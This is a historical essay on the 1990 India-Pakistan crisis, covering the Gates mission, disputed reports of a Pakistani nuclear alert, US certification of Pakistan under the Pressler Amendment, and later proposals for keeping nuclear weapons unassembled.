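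The estimate of 10 to 20 per cent was for the chance of any war between the two countries, not of a nuclear war. Analysts thought war was most likely in the autumn, because the summer heat and then the monsoon would make it hard to move armies. The two embassies thought war highly unlikely, and the State Department's intelligence bureau did not fully share the CIA's alarm. The White House acted because of the possibility that Pakistan would threaten to use nuclear weapons once it began to lose a conventional war, or that India would escalate quickly to prevent this.

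### The Gates mission

Gates, the deputy national security adviser, had spent most of his career at the CIA. He was in Moscow preparing for a summit when the White House announced on 16 May that he would go to South Asia. Bhutto was touring the Middle East and did not meet him. She proposed one meeting place after another until, as Gates told Hersh, he gave up. She has since said that her officials kept the American request from her. She may have preferred to let the president and the army chief take the blame for giving in to American pressure.

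Gates spent 16 hours in Islamabad, according to a contemporary press report reposted by Sikh Heritage Education. On 20 May he told Ishaq Khan and Beg that the American military had war-gamed every plausible conflict between India and Pakistan, and that Pakistan lost all of them. He said Pakistan could expect no American help in a war and had to stop supporting terrorism in Kashmir. According to a Pakistani official quoted in a second report on Sikh Heritage Education, the two men responded with "irritation" to some of Gates's appeals. Ishaq Khan nevertheless assured Gates that the training camps would close.

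The talks apparently covered nuclear weapons as well. One of Beg's colleagues told Hersh that Gates angrily accused Pakistan of having "crossed the line" and developed warheads. According to this officer, the Pakistanis said that a full Indian ground assault could leave them "no option but to go nuclear". The *Far Eastern Economic Review* reported in 1992 that Ishaq Khan had gone further and told Gates that Pakistan would use nuclear weapons early in a war, and that Gates had relayed this to Delhi. None of the mission members interviewed by Chari and colleagues supported this report.

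Gates reached Delhi on 21 May, the day unidentified gunmen killed Maulvi Muhammad Farooq, Kashmir's senior Muslim cleric. Indian troops fired on the mourners and killed as many as a hundred people. Gates told Singh and his ministers that India would win a war but that the long-term costs would greatly exceed any gain. He also passed on the Pakistani promise about the camps, and urged India to improve human rights in Kashmir and stop meddling in Sindh. Singh refused to hold talks with Pakistan while it supported the militants, and he had no message for Gates to take back to Islamabad.

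Participants and observers disagree about whether Gates discussed nuclear weapons in Delhi. *When Bob Gates came calling* (Varadarajan, 2006) quotes the Indian strategist K. Subrahmanyam as saying that Gates "didn't even mention the N word". Subrahmanyam believed that Gates had gone to Islamabad to tell Pakistan that the United States knew it had restarted uranium enrichment and would stop certifying that it had no bomb. Gates has written that he warned the Indians that a war "might go nuclear". Gates was in the room and Subrahmanyam probably was not, but a nuclear warning also makes Gates's mission sound more important.

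Gates offered both governments American satellite intelligence so that each could check that the other had withdrawn from the border, but neither accepted. One American observer suspected that the Indian and Pakistani intelligence services did not want their governments to see anything that might contradict the services' own reports.

### The withdrawal in June

In early June India announced that the tanks it had sent to Mahajan would return to their normal stations. It also proposed that the two countries share more information about exercises, improve contact between local commanders and take steps to prevent airspace violations. Pakistan was cautious at first but agreed to most of these proposals within a year.

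The announcement is hard to reconcile with the tanks' movements. Chari and colleagues report that the units at Mahajan had already left in April, when the desert became too hot for them. They could not establish which armour India withdrew in June, but suggest that it came from other forward positions. Some American analysts thought the withdrawal owed more to the heat than to Indian generosity. India may therefore have presented as a concession a withdrawal it had already largely completed.

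At first, few people thought Gates had succeeded. On 24 May a senior American official told reporters that the situation was "deteriorating very rapidly and ominously". Opinions of the visit improved after the armies relaxed. Clark later said that both governments had used Gates as an "excuse" to back off, and several senior Indians, including the prime minister, told him that the visit had been useful for that reason. This explanation is more plausible than the idea that Gates stopped an imminent war, because the attachés and Chandra had already told Pakistan that India was not going to attack, and Gujral and Yaqub Khan were talking again.

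British papers also describe a serious but fading crisis. A Foreign Office briefing from about March, in the FCO Hong Kong Department's *Ethnic minorities in Hong Kong 1990* (1990), welcomed signs that both sides were trying to "cool things down". The Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *UKHC New Delhi telegram 764 to FCO*, declassified in 2018, describes Rajiv Gandhi, by then in opposition, as critical of the Indian government's handling of Kashmir but convinced that the risk of war was receding. In the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Defence Secretary minute for MT*, released at the same time, the British defence secretary agreed with the foreign secretary that Britain should seek an arms embargo on both countries if fighting broke out.

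The telegram and the minute come from a file that begins on 1 June, so British ministers were still preparing for a possible war after Gates had left. The preceding file on India runs to 25 May and would cover his visit. According to the Margaret Thatcher Foundation, Britain is still withholding it and will reconsider in 2027. Most of what is known about Gates's talks still comes from press reports and the memories of the people involved.

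### Hersh's claims and the replies

Hersh interviewed scores of officials, most of them anonymously. Those he quoted by name included Gates, Oakley and Richard Kerr, who had coordinated the CIA's reporting as its deputy director. Kerr called the crisis "far more frightening than the Cuban missile crisis". Gates said he had been convinced that any war would become nuclear. The details of the alert came mainly from an unnamed American analyst who had attended meetings in the White House situation room. Some of them had already appeared in a similar story in the London *Sunday Times* on 27 May 1990.

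Hersh's first claim was that in the early spring Washington received completely reliable intelligence, perhaps an intercepted message, that Beg had authorised the technicians at Kahuta to assemble nuclear weapons. According to Hersh, Beg was prepared to use them if necessary. One American summarised the message as a warning to India that if it invaded, "we're going to take out Delhi".

Oakley and Clark both deny any knowledge of such an intercept. Beg has rejected the story and says that Pakistan did not have a fully assembled weapon at the time. But Chari and colleagues also spoke to American officials who remembered seeing reports of this kind, so Hersh is unlikely to have invented them. The ambassadors may not have received them. Beg could also have ordered preparations for a bomb and still be telling the truth about assembly, because Pakistan could have had all the parts without putting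 them together. The journalists William Burrows and Robert Windrem later wrote that in May the CIA learned of two finished cores stored near the other components, which Pakistan could have assembled in as little as three hours, but nobody has confirmed this.

Hersh's second claim is that Pakistan evacuated Kahuta. In May, satellite photographs showed what some officials believed were thousands of workers leaving the plant. The analysts thought Pakistan was expecting India to retaliate for a Pakistani nuclear strike. Oakley answered that the evacuation was "not necessarily evidence of war", since Pakistan had always feared an Indian raid on the plant.

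This explanation is simpler than the analysts' theory. Indian politicians had been calling for attacks on Pakistani territory since the spring, and the agreement not to bomb nuclear plants was not yet in force. But Oakley did not tell Hersh whether the plant had been evacuated. In a later discussion among former officials, organised by the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, he referred only to the "supposed evacuation". Nor did he explain why, if workers did leave, Pakistan would have been more afraid of a raid in May than in April, when the speeches were at their worst.

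Hersh's third claim is that a truck convoy carried weapons to an air base. American analysts had identified a suspected nuclear storage site in the mountains of Balochistan, in south-western Pakistan. Satellites and other sources then showed trucks travelling from the site to a nearby airfield while guards cleared the road around them. At the airfield, people who normally worked beside the aircraft could no longer get in. The *Sunday Times* had also reported heavily armed convoys, but said they set out from Kahuta, in the north of the country. There may have been more than one convoy, or the story may have changed as people repeated it.

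Oakley told Hersh that the embassy never had "any hard indications" that warheads had reached an air base, then added, "You could guess that." At the Stimson discussion he made fun of the story by imagining crates labelled "Pakistan Nuclear Devices". Colonel Don Jones, who had been the American air attaché in Islamabad, reminded him of the time "when we found out the trucks were being moved" and said people had blown it out of proportion. Both men rejected Hersh's interpretation of the trucks but appeared to accept that there had been some, though neither said what was in them.

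General Sharma dismissed the idea that Pakistan was preparing for nuclear war as "a lot of bluff and bluster", and said a country's military capability depended on "what you have in your pocket". His remarks are good evidence of how India's most senior soldier regarded Pakistani threats, but much weaker evidence about the trucks, since he may not have known how far even India's own nuclear programme had got.

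Hersh's analyst made the fourth and most alarming claim, that American intelligence eventually saw F-16s "pre-positioned and armed for delivery", with pilots in them. He believed the aircraft were ready to take off on command. Hersh also cited earlier intelligence that Pakistani pilots had practised dropping a nuclear bomb from the F-16 and that engineers had tested a suitable warhead in a wind tunnel.

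Jones called this "the silliest allegation" in the article. Pakistan kept its F-16s in hardened shelters, he said, so a camera would have had to see through three feet of concrete. This is a strong objection to any satellite photograph of armed aircraft, but a weaker one if the information came from somebody at the base, and the analyst did attribute part of his evidence to human sources. American specialists disagreed about whether the F-16 could carry a Pakistani bomb, which is a better reason for doubt. A Pakistani history also dates the first mock test with an aircraft to 27 July. Pakistan might have loaded an untried weapon in desperation, but the claim about armed F-16s has the least support of the four.

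### How much of the account survives

Hersh was wrong about several things that are easier to check than a nuclear alert. He wrote that India had deployed five brigades of its strike corps 50 miles from the border and that Pakistan had openly sent its main tank units to face them, but the attachés found neither deployment. He also described India's decision to admit the attachés as a concession to Gates, although they had been touring Indian positions since February.

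Hersh's chronology also conflicts with the dates of the Gates mission. He placed the worst of the nuclear fears in the last days of May, just before the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, arrived in Washington on the 30th. But the White House had announced the mission on 16 May, and Gates had finished his talks by the 21st, so fears that peaked at the end of the month cannot have been the reason for sending him. Gates told Hersh that he had no "full sense of the danger" until the mission began. The evacuation, the convoy and the aircraft may belong to the first half of May, but Hersh's article does not give their dates.

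The political scientist Devin Hagerty, who wrote one of the first scholarly studies of the crisis, concluded that war had been possible in 1990 but that Hersh had misread the nuclear side of the crisis. Varadarajan lists Hagerty and officials of the time among those who dispute the story that Pakistan was about to deploy nuclear weapons.

Chari and colleagues judge Hersh's account "largely inaccurate" and say that it reflects the most alarmist American views of the time. They also think the diplomats at the Stimson discussion were too dismissive, and that the truth lies somewhere between the two. Their interviews convinced them that Pakistan "was doing something" with its nuclear programme that spring, though they do not claim to know what.

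This reading is reasonable, partly because the diplomats and the analysts were observing different things. An attaché who counts tanks can say with some confidence that an army is not about to invade, but he cannot see whether technicians have moved a uranium core between vaults. The embassies' evidence against an imminent conventional war is therefore much stronger than their evidence against a nuclear alert. Oakley was more worried about the longer term than his jokes suggest. He told Hersh that war might have come in the early autumn, and that once it began there was "a strong likelihood they would have gone all the way".

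The witnesses also had reasons to exaggerate or play down the danger. Many CIA officials were angry that successive administrations had kept certifying that Pakistan had no bomb, and a frightening story about 1990 supported their case. Beg and Sharma thought the Americans had exaggerated the danger to push India and Pakistan into arms control. In a review of the book by Chari and colleagues, the Indian analyst C. Uday Bhaskar called 1990 a "purported nuclear crisis" and noted that there was still no clear consensus about what had happened.

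### Was the alert staged?

Pakistan may have meant American satellites to see its preparations. Chari and colleagues raise the possibility, without endorsing it, that the army moved trucks and guards to make Washington believe Pakistan was readying nuclear weapons. The Americans would then hurry to restrain India, or at least warn Indian leaders of what they had seen. Pakistan would have been signalling through a third party, without needing to threaten India at all.

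Pakistan had a motive to stage an alert. If it really feared that the tanks at Mahajan would cut Sindh off from the rest of the country, it needed to show that an attack would be dangerous. India had tested a nuclear device and Pakistan had not, so Pakistan had more need to demonstrate its capability. South Africa had set a precedent a few years earlier by staging something similar and influencing American policy. Pakistani leaders also knew from American briefings in 1989 how closely the United States was watching their programme.

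Burrows and Windrem described the American evidence as "almost unbelievably explicit" and wrote that intelligence officials later gave some credence to the idea that Pakistan was bluffing. The analyst who spoke to Hersh thought Pakistan had made a "big mistake" by giving the convoy more security than it needed, but the extra guards would make sense if Pakistan wanted the convoy to be noticed. Oakley recalled that Pakistan's military intelligence agency, the ISI, "was putting out all sorts of messages" at the time.

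Pakistan's behaviour over the Indian tanks shows a similar pattern. One American official described its requests for help in April as "panic stricken". Yet the Pakistani corps commander at Lahore was fairly unconcerned about Indian movements, and Chari and colleagues report that one of them found officers relaxed when he visited several Pakistani bases that spring. Another senior officer told them that Pakistan was less worried about an Indian attack than about an Indian crackdown on the Kashmiri militants. Pakistan therefore quite likely exaggerated its fear of the tanks to bring the United States in. That makes it easier to believe that it faked a nuclear alert for the same purpose, although faking an alert is a much bigger step than complaining to an ambassador.

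The main evidence against a bluff is that no Pakistani has admitted to one. This silence is a little surprising, since Beg has often boasted of how well the bomb deterred India and could have claimed credit for the bluff. A bluff would also have been very risky, because pretending to load bombs onto aircraft could easily have lost Pakistan its American aid. The United States did stop the aid that October, though American officials say the decisive evidence arrived in July and had no connection with the crisis.

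A more ordinary explanation is that Pakistan may have feared an air raid on Kahuta, sent the workers home and moved its most valuable components to a safer place under heavy guard. From above, this would look much the same as real or staged preparation for an attack. A genuine precaution, perhaps carried out more visibly than necessary, fits the evidence at least as well as a hoax. It would also explain why Pakistani officers can deny that they were preparing for nuclear war.

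If Pakistan did hope to use the Americans as messengers, the results were mixed. Gates came and urged restraint on both countries, but he gave the harsher message in Islamabad, where he told the president to expect no help in a war and to close the camps. It is also unclear whether India heard about the alert. Hersh's analyst assumed that Pakistan had conveyed its readiness to India, but Chari and colleagues found no evidence that India knew of any Pakistani preparations for a nuclear strike.

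### Why India did not attack the camps

In 1965, India sent troops across the ceasefire line in Kashmir to destroy the places where Pakistani infiltrators assembled. It had reason to cross the Line of Control in 1990 but did not. Subrahmanyam later argued that India held back because each country by then knew the other could assemble nuclear weapons at short notice. General Sundarji, who had commanded the Indian army during Brasstacks, agreed. India had traditionally responded to trouble in Kashmir with an armoured attack across the plains of Punjab, but he thought its leaders hesitated in 1990 "because of the nuclear equation".

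The evidence on what Indian leaders believed is mixed. Sundarji said publicly during the crisis that "any sensible planner" in India would assume that Pakistan had a nuclear weapons capability. Singh's question to the air force suggests that he thought a nuclear attack was at least possible. But Subrahmanyam also reported that a top-secret Indian study had judged the Pakistani nuclear threat "not very significant", and the officials whom Chari and colleagues interviewed denied that they had taken the threat into account. Most likely, Singh and Gujral were more worried than their soldiers and intelligence officers. That could have been enough to deter an Indian attack, since the decision was theirs.

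Yaqub Khan's words in January may have been a nuclear threat, and they came early enough to affect India's decisions. But they were so vague that an Indian minister could have taken them as anything from a lament about Kashmir to an ultimatum. Gates's warning was probably clearer, but it came very late. By 21 May, India had already kept its strike corps at home all spring, sent Chandra to say so, and let American officers check.

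There is little evidence that either message changed an Indian decision. Singh's public language became more aggressive after Yaqub Khan's visit. The BJP wanted strikes on the camps, and the home minister said that war would be "fully justified" if it freed Kashmir from the secessionists, but nobody has produced a military plan that the cabinet approved and then abandoned. On 21 May Indian officials asked Gates to support an arrangement for border patrols that would accept the principle of "hot pursuit", the right to chase militants across the frontier. They evidently did not think that every crossing would lead to a nuclear attack, though they were asking for an agreed procedure and not threatening to act alone.

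India also had good reasons for restraint unrelated to the bomb. It was fighting insurgencies in Kashmir and Punjab, through which its supply lines to the front would have run. Many of its troops had just returned, demoralised, from a failed campaign in Sri Lanka. Pakistani officers claimed that better equipment now let their army fight for 40 days instead of 11, so India could not count on a quick victory. Both countries were close to a fiscal crisis, and Singh's minority government was barely holding together. India had been under much less internal strain in 1965, which weakens Subrahmanyam's comparison.

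Chari and colleagues conclude that neither country could ignore the other's nuclear capability, but that this capability does not seem to have been decisive in preventing a war. The evidence for deterrence is still stronger for 1990 than for 1984 or 1987, because an Indian prime minister had at least asked his air force about a Pakistani nuclear attack. It would be much stronger if a record showed that he mentioned the air force's answer when his government discussed the camps.

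## How the United States tried to verify that Pakistan had no bomb, 1985–90

The Pressler Amendment, an American law of 1985, made aid to Pakistan depend on a yearly finding by the US president that Pakistan had no nuclear explosive device. American officials were better placed than Indian ones to find out, because they had satellites, a large aid programme to bargain with, and the chance to question Pakistan's president in person. But they also badly wanted to find that it had no bomb, because Pakistan was the supply route to the mujahidin, the Afghan fighters resisting Soviet occupation. Reagan and then Bush made the finding each year from 1986 to 1989, but in October 1990 Bush could not.

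### The first limits

President Carter cut off aid to Pakistan in 1979 because of its uranium enrichment at Kahuta. He applied the Symington Amendment of 1976, which barred aid to countries outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty that began enriching uranium for weapons. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979. A few weeks later, Carter's defence secretary told the Chinese leader Deng Xiaoping that Washington would set the nuclear issue aside "for the time being", according to documents published by the Wilson Center. In 1981 the Reagan administration persuaded Congress to exempt Pakistan from the Symington ban for five years, but Congress insisted that aid would stop if Pakistan tested a nuclear weapon.

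A limit on nuclear testing was easy to police because tests are hard to hide, but a country can build a bomb without testing it. In the spring of 1982 American officials discovered that Pakistani agents were trying to buy metal hemispheres of the kind used in nuclear devices. Reagan sent Vernon Walters, a former deputy director of the CIA, to confront General Zia. Zia told Walters that the American information "must be right", then wrote to Reagan that it was a "total fabrication". Walters could not tell whether Zia was badly informed or, as he put it, the "most superb and patriotic liar I have ever met". When Walters returned in October with drawings of the weapon designs, Zia gave his word of honour that Pakistan would not develop a nuclear device.

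Reagan set out his own limits when Zia visited Washington that December. Pakistan was not to assemble or test a nuclear device, transfer the technology for one, violate international safeguards or reprocess plutonium without them. His secretary of state, George Shultz, had just warned him of "overwhelming evidence" that Zia was breaking earlier assurances. Reagan's list added assembly, which a few technicians can carry out indoors, to the earlier limit on testing. The list left out uranium enrichment, Pakistan's main route to a bomb.

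### Five per cent

To close this gap, Reagan signed a letter on 12 September 1984 asking Zia to keep enrichment to five per cent, which is enough for reactor fuel but far too low for a bomb. If Pakistan had respected that limit, it would have had no uranium suitable for a bomb core, and the United States would not have needed to search for one. Inspectors with access to Kahuta could also have checked the limit by taking samples.

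American officials disagreed about what consequences to threaten if Zia ignored the limit on uranium enrichment. According to papers published by Burr, the Pentagon wanted to warn only of the "gravest impact" on relations, while Kenneth Adelman, director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, wanted Reagan to say that aid would end. Adelman argued that softer language would lead Zia to expect American help even if he began stockpiling weapons. In his letter, Reagan told Zia that higher enrichment would have the "same significance" as the activities he had ruled out in 1982, but he did not threaten to cut off aid.

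Zia had accepted the five per cent limit in conversation with the American ambassador, and Washington wanted it in writing. In his reply of 7 November, Zia denied any intention of making a bomb or producing weapons-grade uranium, but did not mention five per cent. He wrote that India had turned down his proposal for mutual inspections and that he had "misgivings" about unilateral gestures. Reagan's White House staff found the letter disappointing and wanted something they could verify. Michael Armacost, a senior State Department official, thought the spoken promise had left the United States "in good shape".

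Pakistan never allowed anyone to verify that it had no bomb. In May 1986, Congressman Stephen Solarz told Pakistani officials that Kahuta was producing weapons-grade uranium. They denied it and rejected his call for independent verification as an intrusion on their sovereignty, saying the relationship had no basis if Washington could not accept their word. The next month, Adelman told the White House that Pakistan had broken the limit and could enrich enough uranium for "one or more nuclear devices". He recommended making Zia choose between enrichment and aid, but the administration preferred to ask for quiet restraint.

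In August 1987 Armacost told Zia that Kahuta had enriched uranium to more than 90 per cent. According to the National Security Archive's *Arrest of Arshed Pervez Sparked Reagan Administration Debate over Sanctions* (2013), Zia laughed this off and said the Americans would "have to accept my word". Adelman's agency proposed technical ways to verify the limit, but Zia offered only a meeting between the head of his Atomic Energy Commission and an American ambassador. By then American officials had known for more than a year that Pakistan was over the limit but had imposed no penalty.

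### The Pressler Amendment

The law required much less of Pakistan than Reagan's letter did. In March 1984 the Senate Foreign Relations Committee approved an amendment by Senators Alan Cranston and John Glenn that would have stopped military sales unless the president certified that Pakistan neither possessed a nuclear explosive device nor was developing or acquiring one. No president could honestly have certified the second part. In April the committee voted nine to eight to replace the amendment with a version sponsored by three Republicans, including Larry Pressler of South Dakota. Congress passed that version into law in August 1985.

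The president now had to certify that Pakistan did not possess a device and that American aid would "reduce significantly the risk" of its possessing one. The second finding, unlike the first, was a matter of judgement rather than fact. State Department analysts had supplied an argument for it in February 1984, when they wrote that Pakistan would feel less need for nuclear weapons if it was well armed with conventional ones. The theory was reasonable, but it also allowed officials to treat each new sign of nuclear progress as a reason to continue the aid.

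In Dawn's *The correct narrative on Pressler*, a Pakistani nuclear historian argues that the Pressler Amendment, which Pakistanis usually remember as a punishment, was "a blessing in disguise" because it saved the aid programme from Cranston and Glenn. Pressler largely agrees, and says in an extract from his memoirs published by Penguin that Cranston's version would have cut off aid sooner. The historian adds that American officials consulted Pakistan before the vote and indicated that the certifications would be issued for as long as the aid package lasted. If that is right, the administration had more or less promised the findings before it had seen the evidence.

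### What counted as possessing a bomb

The new law did not define "possess". Earlier laws had referred to manufacturing or acquiring a device, so State Department lawyers had no precedent to follow. The *Dawn* article summarises a report in which they concluded that a country possessed a device if it had assembled one, or if it had all the components of a working device but kept them in different places. A country that lacked "one or more of the essential elements" did not possess a device, whether it was unable to make the missing part or had decided not to.

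The lawyers had good reason to count a complete set of parts as a bomb. Otherwise Pakistan could have satisfied the law by taking a weapon apart before the president signed the certificate and reassembling it afterwards. If assembly takes hours or days, a dismantled bomb is almost as useful as an assembled one. Under the lawyers' reading, it was not enough for Pakistan to say truthfully that it had no assembled weapon.

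The rule was hard to apply. If Pakistan had weapons-grade uranium metal and a tested package of explosives but had not yet shaped the metal into a core, it possessed no device under the lawyers' reading. It could then complete one with a few weeks of work in a closed workshop, without any change outside the building. The lawyers themselves warned of "grey areas", which depended on when a government had decided to stop short. American analysts therefore had to know both what Pakistan had made and what its leaders had told the technicians not to make.

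Since intelligence on a secret programme is never complete, a president could always defend a certification as his best judgement of the available evidence. This doubt helped Pakistan as long as the president wanted to continue the aid. The lawyers' report was not official policy, and there is no sign that Pakistan saw it. The historian in *Dawn* suggests that Pakistan might have used the report to avoid sanctions, but that would have been possible only if Pakistan had been willing to stop before it made a full set of parts.

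### The certifications of 1986 to 1989

In December 1985, months after the law passed, the Defense Intelligence Agency was trying to confirm a source's claim that Pakistan had "produced an atomic weapon in early October" with Chinese help. Reagan had reportedly told Rajiv Gandhi in October that Pakistan had made a bomb. By July 1986 the State Department believed that Kahuta, running at full capacity, could supply several devices a year, but judged that Pakistan did not have one. Reagan certified this on 27 October in *Memorandum on Determination Pursuant to Section 620E(e) of the Foreign Assistance Act* (1986).

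About a week later a newspaper reported that Pakistan had recently made "dramatic progress" towards a weapon, according to intelligence the administration considered reliable. In the article, preserved as The Black Vault's *Pakistani Atom Weapon Reported Near*, an official said the certification did not imply approval of the Pakistani programme. The report and the certification could both have been accurate, because the law concerned only possession and a country can be very close to a bomb but still lack a core.

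The 1987 finding was more embarrassing because American customs agents had arrested a Pakistani, Arshed Pervez, that July. He had tried to buy a special steel used in centrifuges and beryllium, a metal used to set off nuclear explosions. Another law, named after Solarz, required the United States to end aid if a recipient government or its agents tried to smuggle such goods out of the country. Adelman wanted to invoke it. He also asked Reagan to delay the yearly certification to keep up the pressure on Zia, but Shultz advised Reagan to certify at once.

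On 17 December a jury convicted Pervez, and Reagan informed Congress that Pakistan possessed no nuclear explosive device. Both could be true, because trying to buy centrifuge parts is different from having a bomb. But by the end of the month the State Department's intelligence bureau had concluded that the smuggling network "could not exist" without the Pakistani government's approval and money. In January 1988 Reagan accepted that the Solarz law applied but waived it, together with the Symington ban. Cutting off aid would harm American strategic interests, according to the White House statement held by the Reagan Library (1988).

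Afghanistan was the main reason. The State Department's notes for briefing Congress on the Pervez case had argued against a "hasty reaction" that might weaken Reagan in his talks with Moscow, then at a critical stage. MERIP's *Pakistan After Reagan* (1988) reports that the aid lapsed for six weeks that winter. It argues that Congress accepted the finding because the Afghan negotiations had reached a delicate point, and that Congress had no real assurance that Pakistan had scaled back its programme. Congress did limit the new exemption from the Symington ban to two and a half years, instead of the six Reagan had wanted.

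The Afghan war influenced both what US officials tried to find out and what they did with the results. The Wilson Center documents suggest that some officials feared hearing the truth from Pakistan, since an honest account of its nuclear work would have made certification impossible. Zia had promised not to "embarrass" Reagan, and in the spring of 1987 an assistant secretary of state worried that Zia was nearing a threshold he could not cross without breaking that promise. Private evidence that Pakistan was lying did not force a decision about aid, as a public admission would have.

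None of this proves that the certifications were false. The officials who handled the evidence had a strong interest in one conclusion, but even Adelman, the harshest critic among them, asked Reagan to postpone the 1987 finding and does not seem to have told him it was untrue. The 1988 finding is harder to defend. According to Kampani, Indian officials had information by spring 1988 that Pakistan had at least three devices. If American intelligence knew the same, the certification could have been correct only if the devices still lacked some essential part.

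On 18 November 1988, Reagan signed the determination that Pakistan had no bomb, using exactly the same words as in the two previous years. *Memorandum on Determination Pursuant to Section 620E(e) of the Foreign Assistance Act* (Reagan, 1988) contains no expression of doubt. But he also cautioned that year that it might become impossible to be certain whether Pakistan had a bomb.

Bush signed the next certification in the autumn of 1989. The *Muslim*, the Islamabad newspaper whose former editor had taken Kuldip Nayar to meet A. Q. Khan, welcomed it. American officials later told Chari, Cheema and Cohen that they had certified Pakistan that year knowing it had probably crossed some of the earlier red lines. This was legally possible because the red lines were promises between presidents and the certification covered only finished devices, so Pakistan could exceed the five per cent enrichment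 limit and still be certified.

### The refusal of October 1990

Many Pakistanis believe that Washington enforced the law in 1990 because it no longer needed them. The timing looks suspicious, since the last Soviet troops had left Afghanistan in February 1989. In December 1987 Norman Wulf, the acting head of Adelman's agency, had already written that without real nuclear restraint the United States was unlikely to sustain a significant relationship with Pakistan after the Afghan war.

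However, Bush certified Pakistan once more eight months after the Soviet withdrawal, so the end of the war alone does not explain the refusal. According to American officials, the decisive evidence had arrived only that July. Most likely, the evidence became stronger just as the United States lost its reason for overlooking it. If Reagan had received the same information in 1987, he might well have looked for another waiver.

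Pakistan had little reason to be surprised by the aid cutoff. The historian in *Dawn* says that American officials had warned it, and a reviewer for South Asian Voices thinks that Rabia Akhtar's *The Blind Eye* (2018), a Pakistani history of American policy, has refuted the claim that the United States betrayed Pakistan. The loss was still severe. The Congressional Research Service puts American aid in the 1980s at about $600 million a year. Pressler (1995) told the Senate that almost five years after the cutoff, Pakistan still had not received 28 F-16s it had ordered.

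The refusal was also easier to support than the certifications had been. Analysts could conclude that Pakistan had a bomb from good evidence of one complete set of parts, but to rule one out they had to be confident that no such set existed anywhere in the country.

### Three conditions

The United States then told Pakistan that, to qualify for aid again, it had to stop producing highly enriched uranium, stop turning it into metal, and destroy its existing cores and other bomb components. Nonproarchive's *Pages 72-73 from FCO 177-8* (2023) summarises a British diplomatic paper that records these terms, which the American official Reginald Bartholomew discussed in Islamabad some time after the 1991 Gulf War.

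The conditions follow the order in which a bomb is made. The first two would have stopped Pakistan from adding to its stock, but only the third would have left it without a complete device. The Pakistanis said they had met the first two but could not meet the third for domestic political reasons. They were in effect admitting that they had cores. Bartholomew welcomed the first two steps and offered political cover for the third. He said the president could not possibly sign a certificate while Pakistan still had cores.

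In 1991 the Bush administration tried to loosen the law. The Christian Science Monitor's *Keep the Pressure on Pakistan's Bomb Program* reports that its aid request for the following year left out the Pressler provision. The war with Iraq had just ended, and Congress was unwilling to weaken its rules on nuclear weapons. Bartholomew acknowledged Pakistan's complaint that the amendment was discriminatory but offered little hope that it would change.

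If Pakistan had agreed to destroy its cores, the Americans would have needed a way to confirm that it had done so. They could have relied on indirect evidence, such as intercepted messages, informants, satellite photographs of Kahuta and the goods that men like Pervez tried to buy. Such evidence had been good enough to reveal enrichment above 90 per cent, but it is much better for detecting activity than for showing that an object no longer exists. A core in a vault gives off few signs, and a government that has stopped making cores looks much the same from outside whether it has kept ten or none.

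Inspection would have been more convincing, but inspectors would have needed to check more than the cores Pakistan chose to show them. They would have had to estimate how much highly enriched uranium Kahuta had ever produced and compare that with what they could weigh. If, hypothetically, they estimated past production at 200 kilograms, give or take 20 per cent, Pakistan could have presented 200 kilograms and still hidden another 40, more than enough for a bomb. Better records from the plant would have narrowed the margin, but Pakistan would have had to supply them, and it had refused even to let outsiders verify the five per cent limit.

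Even a perfect inspection would not have settled for long whether Pakistan had a bomb. The conditions, at least as the British paper describes them, required Pakistan to destroy its cores but not to give up the uranium in them. Pakistan would also have kept the workshops, the drawings and the people who had made the first set, and could probably have cast and machined new cores within weeks of deciding to. A president could have correctly certified in October that Pakistan had no device, and Pakistan could have had one by Christmas. To make rebuilding take much longer, Pakistan would have had to dilute its enriched uranium or send it abroad, a far bigger concession than the one its leaders had already called politically impossible.

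### How the warnings sounded in Delhi

American officials spent these years trying to stop Pakistan's programme, but their warnings also made it more believable to India, as Chari, Cheema and Cohen noticed. An American warning was more credible than a boast from A. Q. Khan because the Reagan administration was Pakistan's patron and had good reason to play the programme down.

India received several such signals at sensitive moments. The newspaper report of "dramatic progress" appeared in early November 1986, as Brasstacks was beginning. Early in 1987 the American ambassador in Islamabad said in a speech that Pakistan's nuclear activities were "inconsistent" with a peaceful programme. The Pervez trial then made details of the purchases for Kahuta public. These disclosures gave Pakistan some of the deterrent benefit of a declared bomb without its having to declare one.

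American certification probably had only a limited effect on the crises themselves. Indian officials who wanted to dismiss the threat could quote a signed American statement, issued every year until 1989, that Pakistan had no device. The United States first officially signaled that this had changed in October 1990, when Bush refused to certify, several months after the Kashmir crisis had ended. His refusal would have made a Pakistani bomb harder to doubt in any later crisis. But the Pressler test covered only possession of an explosive device, so India could not learn from the refusal whether Pakistan could deliver one by aircraft, which many Indian officials had doubted that spring.

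## Proposals to keep the bombs unassembled, and the tests of 1998

By 1993 the United States had withheld aid from Pakistan for three years without persuading it to destroy its nuclear cores, and India was no more willing to give up its nuclear option. Some analysts concluded that outsiders were asking for too much and suggested letting both countries keep the means to make bombs, provided neither assembled one. Several Indian strategists also favored unassembled weapons, but they wanted India to accept far fewer restrictions.

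### Four versions of the idea

George Perkovich published his plan in the American journal *Foreign Policy* in 1993. According to Down To Earth's *Safe deterrent* (1993), he reported that the CIA believed neither country "maintains assembled or deployed nuclear bombs" and argued that the two governments could negotiate a detailed, verifiable settlement on that basis. He gave the main terms in his chapter for Johnson and Lewis's volume. India and Pakistan would make a verified agreement not to assemble or deploy nuclear weapons or ballistic missiles. Each could keep the material and knowledge to build a bomb if a nuclear-capable enemy seemed about to attack.

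Perkovich thought it futile to insist that India and Pakistan join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because Indians considered it discriminatory. He also opposed letting the two countries deploy weapons and then trying to manage the danger. The United States and Russia were slowly dismantling what he called a "hair-triggered doomsday machine", and he hoped India and Pakistan could avoid building one.

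India could adopt Jasjit Singh's recessed deterrence without Pakistan's agreement. Ghoshal quotes his wish for weapons that were "politically available at any given time, but militarily 'recessed'". India would need to be able to deploy them within a set period, whose length Singh's definition does not specify. Kampani's *From Existential to Minimum Deterrence* (1998) describes a looser version, in which India had the ability to build weapons but not necessarily a programme to do so. Any state considering nuclear blackmail would have to take this potential into account, so India might never need to use it. This version would cost much less than Singh's, because a country that has to deploy an arsenal on schedule needs finished components, trained crews and plans.

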